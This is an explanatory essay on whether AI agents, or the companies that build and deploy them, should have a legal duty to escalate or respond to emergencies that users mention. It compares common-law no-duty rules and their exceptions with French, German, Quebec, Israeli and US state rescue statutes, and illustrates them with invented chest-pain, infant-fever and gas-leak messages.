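# Should AI agents have a legal duty to rescue people or to escalate emergencies?

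## What the question asks

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks for a company or a user with little step-by-step direction. Insurers use agents to process claims, clinics use them to sort patients by urgency, and utilities use them to answer customers. Some people who write to these companies mention that someone is in danger. The question is whether the law should require the agent, or the companies behind it, to act on such a message. Old legal rules cover when one person must help another, and separate rules cover hospitals, insurers, therapists and gas companies, but legislators and judges made nearly all of them with human staff in mind.

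Three invented messages illustrate the question. In the first, a woman writes to a health insurer's claims agent to appeal a refusal, and adds that her husband has had chest pain since the morning and is waiting for approval to go to hospital. In the second, a parent tells a clinic's triage agent that a baby has a fever and will not wake properly. In the third, a customer asks a gas supplier's service agent to move Thursday's appointment, because the kitchen smells of gas.

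The right advice in each case is public and short. *Chest pain*, a guide from Britain's public health service, the NHS, tells patients to call 999, the emergency number, if the pain came on suddenly and does not go away, and to see a family doctor if it comes and goes. It adds that most chest pain is not a sign of anything serious. The woman didn't say how the pain began or whether it has let up, so the agent would have to ask. The baby is an easier case because the NHS guidance on fever in children lists being drowsy and hard to wake among the reasons to call 999 at once. For a smell of gas, National Gas's *Emergency Contacts* gives the number of a national emergency line and tells people to open doors and windows, light no matches, and leave electrical switches alone.

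Only the triage agent has the job of spotting urgency. The other two have an appeal to process and an appointment to move, and they would complete their tasks by doing only that. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call the general problem under-specification, which means that nobody can write down in advance everything an agent should or should not do. The law deals with this for human agents through implied authority, which lets them do what they reasonably understand the job to need. A human claims clerk who read about the chest pain would probably pause the appeal and tell the woman to call an ambulance, whether or not a rule required it. The software's response depends on how its makers trained it and what instructions the insurer gave it.

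### From advice to action

A company can respond in several ways, which differ in how much it does without the user's approval and how widely it shares the user's information. The table lists these responses from least to most intrusive, using the gas message as an example.

| Response | What it would mean for the smell of gas | Escalation or rescue? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the user to call for help | The agent gives the emergency number and the safety advice | Neither: the user must do the rest |
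| Pass the case to a human | An employee takes over the conversation | Escalation |
| Notify a contact the user chose earlier | A relative or neighbour receives a text | Escalation |
| Call the emergency services | The agent reports the leak and the address | Both |
| Act directly | The company sends an engineer or shuts off the supply | Rescue |

Escalation means passing a matter from the agent to someone who can act on it. Rescue means acting directly to remove the danger, and includes calling the emergency services. That call is the one step that counts as both, so people can argue about a "duty to rescue" and a "duty to escalate" without noticing that they mean different things. Someone who thinks it absurd for an insurer's software to call an ambulance may not object to requiring it to alert an employee.

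The less intrusive response is sometimes the more useful one. The baby's parent is in the room, has a phone and can give the address, while the agent may have none of these advantages, so telling the parent to call 999 is probably the quickest way to get help. In the chest-pain message, however, the husband is staying at home because the couple think they need the insurer's approval, and an emergency number alone may not persuade them to seek care. An employee who could approve the visit, or explain that nobody should wait for approval, could do more.

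British gas law already gives the duty to escalate and the duty to rescue to different companies. A gas supplier that learns of a leak has a duty to escalate: it must report the leak "forthwith" to the emergency reporting service, but does not have to go to the site. The company that runs the pipes has the duty to rescue, so it must attend as soon as is reasonably practicable and stop the leak within 12 hours. Whoever is responsible for the premises must also take reasonable steps to shut off the supply (*A guide to the Gas Safety (Management) Regulations 1996 (as amended)*, published by HSE, Britain's health and safety regulator).

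The guide also covers customers who contact the wrong company. Suppliers need adequate arrangements for misdirected calls, and HSE suggests staff training and a script that collects the same details an emergency operator asks for. Suppose the supplier's agent moves the appointment and does nothing else. The duty applies to a supplier that "is notified" of an escape, and on a natural reading this supplier has been notified, even though no employee saw the message. The supplier chose the agent as the way for customers to reach it, so it would seem to have a weak case for arguing that a message processed only by software is not notification.

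Companies can also cut the user off, a response that does not belong in the table. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, recounts that OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia in June 2025 over concerning behaviour, and decided after internal deliberation not to notify the authorities. Suspension ends the conversation without alerting anyone who could help. The worry in such cases is also that the user will hurt somebody else, whereas in the three messages the danger is to the user's own household.

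### Who could hold the duty

The duty could fall on the developer, which builds the AI model or the agent; the deployer, which puts the agent to work (here the insurer, the clinic and the gas supplier); a named employee of either; or the agent itself.

Most legal writing focuses on the two companies. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, examines when developers and deployers should pay for harm their agents do, and argues that existing law needs some adjustments but no overhaul. He also distinguishes people by how much control they have over the AI's use, contrasting a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know AI is involved. The people in the three messages are closer to the patient, because they contacted an insurer, a clinic and a gas company and got whatever agent each had installed.

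That is a reason to look to the deployer first, but the deployer may know little about how the model handles a rare message, and the developer may not know that its model is answering gas customers. A proposal in JOLT Digest, from the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, would divide the responsibilities. Deployers would have to set up real collaboration between humans and AI, developers would have to demonstrate that the technology is robust, and both would have to monitor the system in use and report failures. In the gas example, the developer would be responsible for whether the system notices the mention of a smell, and the supplier for whether someone is available to take the case.

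One advantage of a named employee, such as a duty nurse at the clinic, is that a regulator can find them. But according to the same proposal, rules requiring a human "in the loop" falsely assume that the human is capable of intervening. An employee nominally responsible for thousands of conversations may be unable to rescue anyone, and would mostly be useful as someone to blame.

An AI agent cannot hold a legal duty today because it is not a legal person. Legal personhood is the capacity to have rights and duties. Software lacks it, but companies have it, which is why they can owe damages or face prosecution. The word "agent" is a little misleading, because in law an agent is someone who has agreed to act for another person and under that person's control. Riedl and Desai point out that software doesn't agree to anything, and that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties,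 whereas software agents cannot. Some scholars would still like to give AI agents legal duties of their own.

Air Canada has come close to arguing that its chatbot was legally responsible for what it told a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot had told the customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. The tribunal member understood this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. He held that the airline owed the customer a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to act with reasonable care towards him, because it was selling him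 a service, and he awarded $650.88 in damages.

The Air Canada decision is good evidence about who pays when a deployer's software gets something wrong, but much weaker evidence about emergencies. The airline's chatbot gave false information, which is a harmful act, whereas an insurer whose agent ignores a report of chest pain has failed to act. The common law imposes no general duty to help a stranger, and the tribunal did not need to consider what a company must do with information that a customer gives its chatbot.

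Legislatures have moved in the same direction as the tribunal. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, or point to the fault of others. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which traces such laws to the worry that companies will shift liability onto their software. Tennessee followed in April 2026 by excluding artificial intelligence, software programs and any type of machine from its code's definition of a "person", as the legislative record in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) shows. An Ohio bill would go further. Strohacker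 (2025) explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* that the bill, as introduced, would prohibit AI systems from bearing liability and require developers, manufacturers and owners to prioritise safety in design.

For now, then, any duty falls on people and companies. A law that denies personhood to software stops the gas supplier from claiming that the software itself was responsible, but does not by itself require the supplier to pass on the message.

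### Crimes, damages and regulators' rules

"Legal duty" can mean at least three quite different things. It can mean that ignoring an emergency is a crime, in which case the state prosecutes and a court can impose a fine or, on an individual, prison. Criminal liability often depends on what the defendant knew, which is a problem when only software processed the message. A criminal duty can also allow for practical difficulties. Under Britain's *Gas Safety (Management) Regulations 1996*, as originally made, a pipeline company that fails to stop a gas leak within 12 hours commits an offence, but has a defence if it could not reasonably have done so and stopped the leak as soon as it could.

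Liability in damages works through lawsuits by the people harmed. The husband, or his widow, would have to show that the insurer owed him a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that he would have fared better if it had. The last can be hard to prove, since he might have died anyway. Courts don't act until someone is hurt and sues, although the prospect of a lawsuit may make companies careful beforehand. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes advance regulation of the most capable AI models as "anemic" and expects tort law, which covers claims of this kind, to be the main way they are governed until that changes.

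A regulator's rule can apply before anything has gone wrong. US pipeline operators must have written procedures for receiving, identifying and classifying notices that call for an immediate response, and for responding promptly when someone detects gas inside a building (FindLaw). A newer wording, which the Alabama Public Service Commission (2025) uses in its training material on emergency plans, adds a line of communication to the local 911 call centre. An inspector can check for these procedures before any emergency and need not prove that their absence injured anyone. The categories overlap, since the British gas duties are both regulatory rules and a basis for prosecution. Still, someone could support requiring insurers to test their agents on messages about chest pain without supporting the prosecution of an insurer whose agent misses one.

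### The positions, and the facts they depend on

Defenders of the common-law rule would treat AI companies like everyone else, with no duty to help unless they have a special relationship with the person or have already begun to help. Others prefer the rule in civil-law countries such as France and Germany, where a bystander who can safely help must do so, and would extend it to companies that run agents. A narrower proposal would give triage agents a duty to whoever turns up, similar to that of a hospital emergency department. In insurance, the main proposal is to hold agents to the existing deadlines for urgent claims. Lior wants AI firms to have a duty to warn or protect, like the one courts first imposed on psychotherapists, and an article in Fortune (2026) raises the question of whether a company's failure to intervene should count as negligence. People who distrust open-ended duties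 would rather have legislators specify in advance what triggers the duty and what response it requires, as the gas regulations do.

These camps disagree about principle, but much of their dispute is about facts. They disagree about whether agents can recognise an emergency that a user mentions only in passing, and about how much harm false alarms do. Most chest pain is harmless, so an agent that called an ambulance at every mention of it would send out many unnecessarily, while one that passed every mention to an employee might delay help in the serious cases. Privacy is also at issue, because a company can hardly act on emergencies in conversations it does not examine, and it is unclear how much examination a duty would require. A duty also helps only if companies respond to it by building better agents. They might instead attach an emergency number to every reply, or withdraw agents from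 the places where people are most likely to report that something is wrong.

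## The case against a general duty

Under the common law, the judge-made law of countries such as England, the United States and Canada, someone who sees a stranger in danger need not help. Weinrib (1980), in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*, found that courts in these countries had uniformly refused to create a general duty to rescue, although critics had long called the rule callous. What the insurer, the clinic and the gas supplier owe under this rule depends on how wide its exceptions are.

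### A drowning in Pennsylvania

In September 1957 John Bigan was strip-mining coal in Pennsylvania. One trench on his land had walls 16 to 18 feet high and held eight to ten feet of water. Joseph Yania, who ran another strip mine, came over with a companion to discuss business, and Bigan asked them to help him start a pump in the trench. Yania jumped in from the top of the wall and drowned. His widow sued, claiming that Bigan had taunted her husband into jumping, failed to warn him of the danger, and then done nothing to save him.

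The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania rejected the suit in *Yania v. Bigan* (1959) before any trial, so it had to assume that everything the widow alleged was true. Justice Benjamin Jones wrote that taunting a child might conceivably be negligent, but not taunting an adult in full possession of his faculties. He also found that Yania, a strip-mine operator, did not need a warning about a trench full of water. The fact that Bigan saw Yania in peril "imposed upon him no legal, although a moral, obligation or duty" to help, unless Bigan was legally responsible for putting him there. Jones did not consider whether Bigan could have saved Yania easily, because the rule did not depend on it.

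Jones relied on section 314 of the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law that the American Law Institute publishes and judges often follow. *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties* (Schwartz and Appel, 2011) quotes the successive versions. In the 1934 text, a person's realisation that someone needs help "does not of itself impose upon him a duty" to act. The 1965 text applies the same rule to a person who *should* realise it. Lawyers could dispute whether an insurer "knows" what only its AI agent has read, but under section 314 that knowledge would not by itself create a duty to act.

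Lawyers distinguish misfeasance, which is harmful action, from nonfeasance, which is a mere failure to help. Abraham and Kendrick (2023) note the common view that duties to act are exceptional. The line between misfeasance and nonfeasance is not always obvious. Weinrib compares a driver who fails to brake and hits a pedestrian with a man who refuses to throw a rope to someone drowning. Both failed to do something, and both victims would have been fine otherwise. Weinrib argues that the cases differ because the driver helped to create the danger by driving, while the drowning person was in danger before the other man came along. The Third Restatement takes a similar approach. It drops the contrast between acting and failing to act as potentially misleading, and states that a person whose conduct has not created a risk of physical harm has no duty, subject to a list of exceptions.

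### The exceptions, tried on the three messages

**Creating the danger.** Someone who creates a continuing risk must take reasonable care to limit the harm, even if he did nothing wrong. For example, a driver in a blameless collision has to prevent further injury to the other driver. Weinrib applies the same reasoning to people who make an existing danger worse. Hiding a rope so that nobody else can throw it to someone in danger is misfeasance, whereas merely refusing to throw it is nonfeasance. He cites a 1935 New York case in which a department store took on a duty to an ailing customer by moving her to an infirmary where other help could not reach her.

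None of the three companies caused the original emergency, except perhaps the gas supplier, which sold the gas but does not run the pipes. The agents' replies may matter more, since an agent that answers every message is rarely just a bystander. If the claims agent says that the appeal is under review and the couple should wait for a decision, it gives them a reason to keep the husband at home. If the triage agent offers the baby a routine appointment on Friday, the parent may conclude that nothing is urgent. The insurer and the clinic would then struggle to claim they did nothing. The gas example is harder, since a message confirming the new appointment contains no advice about the smell, though a customer might take it as a sign that the smell can wait.

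**Special relationships.** The Third Restatement lists relationships that carry a duty of reasonable care, including carrier and passenger, innkeeper and guest, school and student, landlord and tenant, and a business and the people who enter its premises. A separate provision covers therapists whose patients threaten others. A customer who writes in a chat window doesn't enter any premises, so none of the three messages fits the list neatly, but courts may add to it.

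In *Elephant Insurance Company, LLC v. Lorraine Kenyon* (2022), the Supreme Court of Texas declined to require an insurer to protect people's safety during a claims call. Kenyon had skidded into a guardrail on a wet road and called her car insurer. She asked whether the company wanted pictures, and the call-centre employee told her to go ahead. Her husband arrived and was taking photographs when another driver lost control and hit him. He died on the way to hospital. The insurer had trained the employee to encourage photographs but not to ask whether callers were safe. Justice John Devine held that an insurer must handle customers' claims in good faith, without unreasonable refusals or delays, but that this duty does not extend to their physical safety.

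The health insurer's lawyers would cite this decision, but it helps them less than it first appears to. Devine stressed that the Kenyons could judge the roadside far better than an employee in Virginia, and that Kenyon had felt safe and expected no safety advice. The woman in the chest-pain message can see her husband but may not know what his pain means, and she has told the insurer about it. The couple are also waiting for the insurer's decision, which brings her complaint closer to the unreasonable delay that the duty of good faith covers. The outcome in Texas was also uncertain, since the full court of appeals had earlier ruled for Kenyon.

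**Undertakings.** A person who starts to help, or promises to, must use reasonable care if carelessness would increase the danger or if the other person relies on the help. The helper can owe this duty even to someone they never dealt with. Section 324A of the Second Restatement, which a judge quotes in the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Bjerke v. Johnson*, covers services that the provider should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. This matters for the baby and the husband, because neither of them wrote the message.

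The triage agent fits this exception well, because the clinic offers to judge how urgent a case is and the parent relies on that judgment. The claims agent fits badly, because the court in Devine held that answering a call and guiding a customer through the first steps of a claim is not a protective service, and that leaving out a safety warning is an omission. The gas agent has agreed to move appointments. In a case about workers using paint pumps, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a company that had agreed only to sell and install the pumps and give basic training owed no wider duty to teach safety. By the same reasoning, the gas agent's agreement does not extend to looking out for leaks.

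The Third Restatement also lets a court find a duty in a statute that requires someone to protect others, even if the legislature did not provide for lawsuits. An American court might draw on the rules that require pipeline operators to prepare for reports of gas. Schwartz and Appel, who work at a law firm that defends companies, regard this as the most dramatic change in the chapter. They object that almost any protective law could become a basis for damages, and that companies need to know in advance which conduct will make them liable. Their concern about notice has some force for AI agents, because a company that deploys one agent in fifty states would face fifty court systems interpreting a growing body of AI law.

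### Does screening create a duty?

The common law does not require the gas supplier to scan messages for signs of danger. But if it installs software that scans every message, it may have given an undertaking.

A supplier that scans messages for emergencies without telling its customers is probably not liable for carelessly missing one. The customer could not have relied on a scan he didn't know about, and missing his message leaves him where he would have been without the scan. The answer could change if the scan replaced something better. If employees used to read every message, and the supplier reassigned them because the software would catch the urgent ones, a careless scan might leave customers worse off than before. A court would have to decide whether to compare the careless scan with no scan or with the employees' review, and Weinrib points out that the distinction between harming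 and not helping needs such a baseline.

The customer's case is much stronger if the supplier has advertised that it watches for emergencies, because someone who has read this may report a smell of gas in the chat window instead of calling the emergency line. The Third Restatement counts a promise as an undertaking and accepts that it can protect a whole class of people. The duty would still extend only as far as the promise, so a company that advertised screening for suicidal messages would not have promised to notice gas leaks.

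The safest course for a company, then, is not to scan, and the riskiest is to scan and tell customers about it. Ramakrishnan similarly warns that the threat of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. This concern is reasonable but easy to overstate. An undertaking requires only reasonable care, so a supplier with a well-tested scan would not owe damages just because it missed one oddly worded message. The supplier can also tell customers to ring the emergency line and not to wait for a reply. And if every supplier had to scan, companies could no longer lower their exposure by choosing not to. The risk of discouraging companies therefore counts against relying on the undertaking rule, but only weakly against a general duty.

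### Liberty and the choice among rescuers

The legal scholar Richard Epstein's *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973) gives the most elaborate defence of the rule. Epstein argues that tort law should make people pay for the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless, and for nothing else. In his view, its first task is to set the boundaries of individual liberty. He grants that the conduct of people who stand by may be outrageous, but denies that a legal system that leaves them alone must be outrageous too. He also accepts, as a drawback of liberty, that it will sometimes conflict with the social good.

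Epstein's main argument is that there is no principled way to limit a duty to rescue. Suppose the law requires any rescue that puts little burden on the rescuer. If someone will almost certainly die without a donation, a rich person who would hardly notice the money must give it. Or suppose a rescue is expensive, but the victim offers to cover the full cost. The rescuer no longer has a reason to refuse, so the law would force him to accept the offer, and people would lose the freedom to turn down a contract. Weinrib, who disagrees with Epstein, calls this argument the most powerful objection to a duty of easy rescue.

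A more practical objection is that many people may have failed to help. If fifty people on a beach watch a swimmer drown, it is hard to say which one the family should sue, and it seems unfair to pick one. Weinrib replies that courts already deal with accidents that several careless people caused. The victim collects damages once, and the defendants can make each other share the cost.

James Barr Ames, in *Law and Morals* (1908), was among the critics who proposed a duty limited to easy rescues, where one person can remove another's danger without significant risk or inconvenience to himself. Jeremy Bentham had suggested much the same more than a century earlier. This limit would not require heroic rescues, but it does not answer Epstein's example of the rich donor, for whom giving is also easy.

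Weinrib tries to close that gap. He first points out that if causing harm were the only ground of liability, as in Epstein's theory, employers would have no duty to help endangered employees, but under the common law they do. The law also already requires help from some people who did not create the danger. In one Canadian case, a police officer was liable because he found that a sign warning of roadworks had been knocked down and did not warn drivers. He could hardly have negotiated a fee with every driver, and nobody thinks the police should sell warnings. Weinrib concludes that the law tends to impose a duty where the freedom to bargain has no social value. This answers the forced contract well, since a drowning man is in no position to bargain. It answers the donation less well, because a starving man isn't either, so Weinrib has to rely mainly on the requirement of an emergency to distinguish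 a duty to rescue from a duty to donate.

### When the bystander is software

An AI agent cannot die in a rescue, lose free time or resent being ordered to help, and it has no liberty for the law to protect. Any part of Epstein's argument that still applies must therefore concern the company that owns or runs the agent.

Little of the case against a duty applies to the least demanding response, such as adding the emergency number to a reply about a smell of gas. Once the agent is running, this costs the supplier almost nothing. In Weinrib's terms, it is hard to see any social value in the supplier's freedom to charge for that advice or withhold it.

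The cost of passing cases to employees can add up. Suppose an insurer's agent receives a million messages a month and flags one in a hundred, and an employee needs five minutes to check each. That is roughly 830 hours of work a month, or about five full-time jobs. A large insurer could afford them, but Ames had in mind a bystander who meets a drowning man perhaps once in his life, while the insurer would have flagged messages to check every hour. The result of a "no significant cost" test depends on whether a court counts the cost of one message or of the whole system.

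Epstein's question about where a duty to rescue would stop is also harder to answer for AI agents. Software that can spot chest pain could presumably spot a customer who skips meals to pay the premium or has stopped taking a medicine because of its price. Those people may be in danger too. Anyone who proposes a duty for agents has to say which of these messages count, because "emergency" is a vaguer limit for a company that reads a million messages than for a man standing beside a pond.

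Choosing among rescuers is mostly not a problem here, because the customer wrote to one company. A milder version of the problem remains between the developer and the deployer, but Weinrib's answer about sharing the cost seems adequate there.

The distinction between harming and not helping still holds, but it may protect companies less than they expect. Weinrib discusses an English case from 1855 in which a man dug a hole in a highway and left it unlit, and a traveller was injured at night. The defendant argued that the complaint was only about the missing light, but the judges treated digging the hole and failing to light it as a single act. A claimant could make a similar argument against an insurer that closes its phone line, sends every customer to an AI agent, and never checks whether the agent can recognise an emergency. The comparison is imperfect, because a claims agent is not dangerous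 in itself as a hole in the road is, but it would be strongest where the company had removed every other way to reach it.

### What scholars of AI and negligence propose

Recent proposals for applying negligence, the tort of causing harm through carelessness, to AI mostly concern systems that do damage. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen developers' duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Ramakrishnan also proposes a malfunction doctrine, under which a person injured by a model that clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safe performance could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. This doctrine could readily apply to a triage agent that told the parent to let the baby sleep. Whether it covers the claims agent would depend on whether customers may legitimately expect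 an insurer's software to react to chest pain, and the doctrine needs an answer to roughly that question before it can apply.

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) examines foreseeability, the requirement that a defendant could have anticipated the harm. Developers may argue that nobody could have predicted the unusual way an agent injured someone. Abungu replies that this unpredictability results from their own design choices, since they often choose performance over interpretability. Abungu therefore argues that courts deciding whether a duty exists should consider broad categories of harm, and treat it as foreseeable that agents will injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse. Courts would still use the detailed facts to decide whether the company was careless and whether the injury was too remote.

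This would change the outcome of some cases. In *Kenyon*, Devine called foreseeability the dominant consideration and asked whether anyone could have foreseen the specific danger that a husband would arrive later and be hit while taking photographs. A court that considered only the general danger of standing beside a wet road would have found the harm much easier to foresee.

One of Abungu's opening examples comes close to a failure to rescue: a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a cardiac patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. But the hospital had already taken the patient on, so few people would call it a bystander. The insurer, by contrast, has taken on a claim but not the husband's care. A court could accept that ignoring his chest pain might foreseeably kill him and still dismiss the case, because under section 314 knowing of the danger would not by itself give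 the insurer a duty to act.

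## The case for a general duty, as in civil-law countries

France and Germany make it a crime to ignore a stranger in serious danger when helping would be safe. Both are civil-law countries, where the law rests mainly on codes that legislatures enact. Quebec, which shares that tradition, has a similar duty. Israel adopted one in 1998, and a few American states depart from the common-law rule. The wording of these statutes varies a good deal, and it determines how far they already apply to companies that run AI agents.

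### Seven rescue statutes

Germany's duty to rescue is in section 323c of the Criminal Code, available in English from juris, an online publisher of federal law. France's is in the second paragraph of article 223-6 of the Penal Code, which a minister quoted in an answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Service-Public's *What is non-assistance to a person in danger?* (2026), a French government guide, also gives the higher penalties for child victims. Québec's duty is in section 2 of the Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms, and Kaufman's *Chapter C-12 (Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms)* reproduces the French text with its exemptions. The other laws with such a duty are Israel's *Lo Ta‘amod ‘al Dam Re‘ekha Law, 5758-1998* (1998), Vermont's *Emergency medical care* (1968), Minnesota's *Good Samaritan Law* (2025) and Rhode Island's *Duty to assist* (1984).

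| Law | Who has the duty | Trigger | Help that suffices | Exemptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | "Whoever" | An accident, common danger or emergency where help is necessary and reasonable to expect | No particular form | Substantial danger to the helper; breach of other important duties | Up to one year in prison, or a fine |
| France | Anyone who voluntarily withholds help | A person in peril | Acting personally or calling for help | Risk to the helper or others | Up to five years and €75,000; seven years and €100,000 if the victim is under 16 |
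| Quebec | Every person | Someone's life is in peril | Necessary and immediate physical help, given personally or by calling for aid | Risk to the helper or others; another reasonable ground | None in section 2 |
| Israel | A person able to help | A sudden event puts someone close by in serious and immediate danger | Help, including notifying the authorities or someone else who can help | Danger to the helper or others | A fine |
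| Vermont | A person who knows of the danger | Grave physical harm, unless others are already helping | Reasonable assistance | Danger to the helper; interference with important duties to others | Up to $100, for wilful breach |
| Minnesota | A person at the scene who knows, including a corporation | Grave physical harm | Reasonable assistance, which may include seeking police or medical help | Danger to the helper or others | Petty misdemeanor |
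| Rhode Island | A person at the scene who knows | Grave physical harm | Reasonable assistance | Danger to the helper or others | Up to six months in prison, $500, or both |

Three of these laws would hardly ever apply to the insurer, the clinic or the gas supplier, because they cover only people who are physically near the victim. Minnesota comes closest in one respect, since it defines "person" to include corporations and the scene of an emergency to include areas exposed to a release of hazardous materials. A kitchen that smells of gas would probably qualify, but it would probably be hard to argue that the supplier's agent is in the kitchen. An agent running on a speaker in the same room might be a harder case.

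The laws of Germany, France, Quebec and Vermont do not mention the scene, but they apply differently to the three messages. A gas leak counts as a "common danger" under German law before anyone feels ill, whereas Quebec law requires that a life be in peril. The baby's age would raise the maximum penalty in France but makes no difference under the German section.

A phone call is often enough to fulfil the duty to rescue. Éducaloi's *Helping Someone in Danger*, a plain-language guide for Quebec, explains that people can meet the duty by contacting the police, firefighters or an ambulance. In France, however, the minister told the Assemblée nationale that article 223-6 appears to offer a choice between acting and calling for help, but that case law requires both when the situation demands it.

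### The bank lobby in Essen

In October 2016 an 83-year-old man went to a Deutsche Bank branch in Essen, Germany, to make a transfer. It was a public holiday and no employees were there, but customers could still use the machines in the lobby. He slipped, hit his head, tried to stand, fell twice more and lay unconscious in the middle of the room. Four customers walked around or over him and finished their banking. The fifth called an ambulance, according to DW's *Not-so-good Samaritans fined in man's death* (2017). The injured man waited 20 minutes for first aid and died about a week later.

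Police identified the four from security footage and their banking data. One was too ill to stand trial. In September 2017 a judge fined the others €3,600, €2,800 and €2,400, according to the BBC's *Germans fined over man, 83, left to die in bank branch*. At least two of them said they had taken him for a homeless man sleeping in the heated lobby. A prosecutor doubted this, because the man was well dressed and had no bags or sleeping bag.

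A medical expert testified that the man would probably have died even if help had come sooner. That evidence could have defeated a claim for damages by the family, but the German offence is failing to help, regardless of what the help would have achieved. Maastricht University's comment on the judgment, *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue*, treats section 323c as an example of a duty to act that comes from a statute rather than a relationship. In Pennsylvania the customers, like Bigan, would have had no legal duty to help.

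The bank's cameras recorded the man on the floor, but the defendants were customers. It would be odd to say that the bank knew about him just because a camera was running. The insurer's AI agent is a harder case because it processes the words "chest pain" and replies to the person who sent them. The main obstacle to applying these statutes is that it is unclear whether this amounts to the insurer knowing anything.

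### Must a human know of the danger?

Under French law, a witness commits an offence only if they know of the danger and choose not to help, according to Service-Public. *Failure to Provide Assistance*, from the law firm MTR Legal's glossary, likewise describes the German offence as an intentional refusal. The German code supports that reading, since nearby sections on water pollution and dangerous construction set separate penalties for negligence, while section 323c does not.

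If software alone processed the chest-pain message, nobody at the insurer was aware of the husband. Managers may have known that some customers would report emergencies, but that is different from knowing about this emergency. On an ordinary reading, no one has committed the offence.

A French case makes this less certain. One night in September 1999, a woman telephoned the weekend on-call doctor around midnight because her husband was vomiting. The doctor diagnosed gastroenteritis over the phone and prescribed an anti-nausea drug. She rang again at seven in the morning, and again he did not visit. Her husband was 52, smoked, and had felt chest pains a few days earlier. He was having a heart attack, which doctors did not detect until the following day. The appeal court in Versailles gave the on-call doctor a six-month suspended sentence.

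The doctor argued that he could not have ignored a danger he had failed to recognise. The Cour de cassation (2009), France's highest court for criminal cases, upheld his conviction. It found that by neglecting his on-call duties he had voluntarily made himself unable to assess the danger, so he could not seriously claim to have been unaware of it. The patient's own doctor had reached the same wrong diagnosis, but this made no difference because the charge was not about the mistake.

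This reasoning applies less well to the director of a clinic that sends every patient to a triage agent and assigns nobody to read the urgent cases. A prosecutor could argue that the clinic, too, had left no human able to recognise the danger. But the doctor had answered both calls himself and had a professional duty to assess that patient, whereas the director never heard of the baby. The reasoning applies much better to a duty nurse who leaves flagged cases unread than to the director. It applies least well to the insurer, because customers don't ask a claims department to assess their symptoms.

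A more recent conviction concerned a failure to escalate. In December 2017 Naomi Musenga, who was 22, called the emergency medical service in Strasbourg. The operator mocked her, and Musenga died in hospital a few hours later. The hospital's director told Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, that the operator should have passed the call to a doctor. The newspaper also reported that prosecutors found Musenga was already beyond treatment when she called, and that the operator did not stand trial for manslaughter. The court still convicted the operator of failing to assist a person in danger and gave her a 12-month suspended sentence, two months more than the prosecution had requested (*Affaire Musenga*, Le Quotidien du Médecin, 2024).

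Both French defendants were on the telephone, so distance alone does not rule out the offence. But both were human, and if an AI agent had answered Musenga's call and failed to transfer it, the court would have had no operator to convict.

### Can a company commit the offence?

Under article 121-2 of France's Penal Code, a company or other legal person is criminally responsible for offences that its organs (such as the board or the chief executive) or representatives commit on its behalf. In cases of unintentional offences, the Cour de cassation (2017) requires judges to identify the organ or representative involved, ordering further investigation if necessary. A court would presumably be at least as strict about failure to assist, because that offence depends on what someone knew.

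The insurer's agent is unlikely to count as either. Boeringer and Millerand, in an article for the law firm Clifford Chance, say there must be a "human substratum" behind a company's guilt. The law firm Soulier Avocats reports that in June 2022 the Cour de cassation accepted a holding company as the organ of a company it controlled, so an organ need not be a human being. But unlike an AI agent, a holding company is a legal person with its own directors.

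Software's "knowledge" can therefore matter for one legal purpose and not another. Notice of a gas leak depends on whether a report arrived, while the French offence depends on what somebody was aware of when they chose to do nothing.

German courts, unlike French ones, can convict only individuals of crimes, although authorities can separately fine companies for some of their managers' offences. The same message can therefore have different legal consequences in the two countries.

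Suppose a senior claims manager reads the message about chest pain, realises it is serious, and leaves it in the queue because company policy is never to interrupt an appeal. In France the manager could face up to five years in prison. A French court could also convict the insurer, if the manager was its representative and acting on its behalf. In Germany the manager could face up to a year in prison, but a German court could not convict the insurer.

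Suppose only the agent processed the message and the husband died. A conviction for failure to assist seems unlikely in either country, but French prosecutors could consider charging the insurer with involuntary manslaughter, which covers carelessness. The Cour de cassation (2010) upheld a €20,000 fine on Nice's university hospital for this offence, and confirmed that ordinary fault is enough to make an organisation liable even if it caused the death indirectly. After a patient died on a stretcher in a Paris emergency waiting room in December 2018, an investigating judge sent the city's public hospital body to trial on a charge of negligently causing her death by failing to adapt its arrangements, according to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement de la 31ème chambre du tribunal correctionnel de Paris* (2026).

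That charge fits cases involving AI agents better. Prosecutors would still need to identify an organ or representative at fault, but the fault could be a careless decision months earlier, such as approving an agent that nobody had tested on emergencies. In Germany, prosecutors would need to find an individual whose own carelessness caused the death, which is difficult when dozens of people at two companies each contributed a small part of the decision.

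Even the two French offences together leave a gap. Failure to assist doesn't require proof that help would have worked, but someone must have been aware of the danger. Manslaughter can be charged without that awareness, but prosecutors must prove that help would have prevented the death. Neither charge would succeed if only software read the message and the husband would have died anyway, as the man in Essen probably would have.

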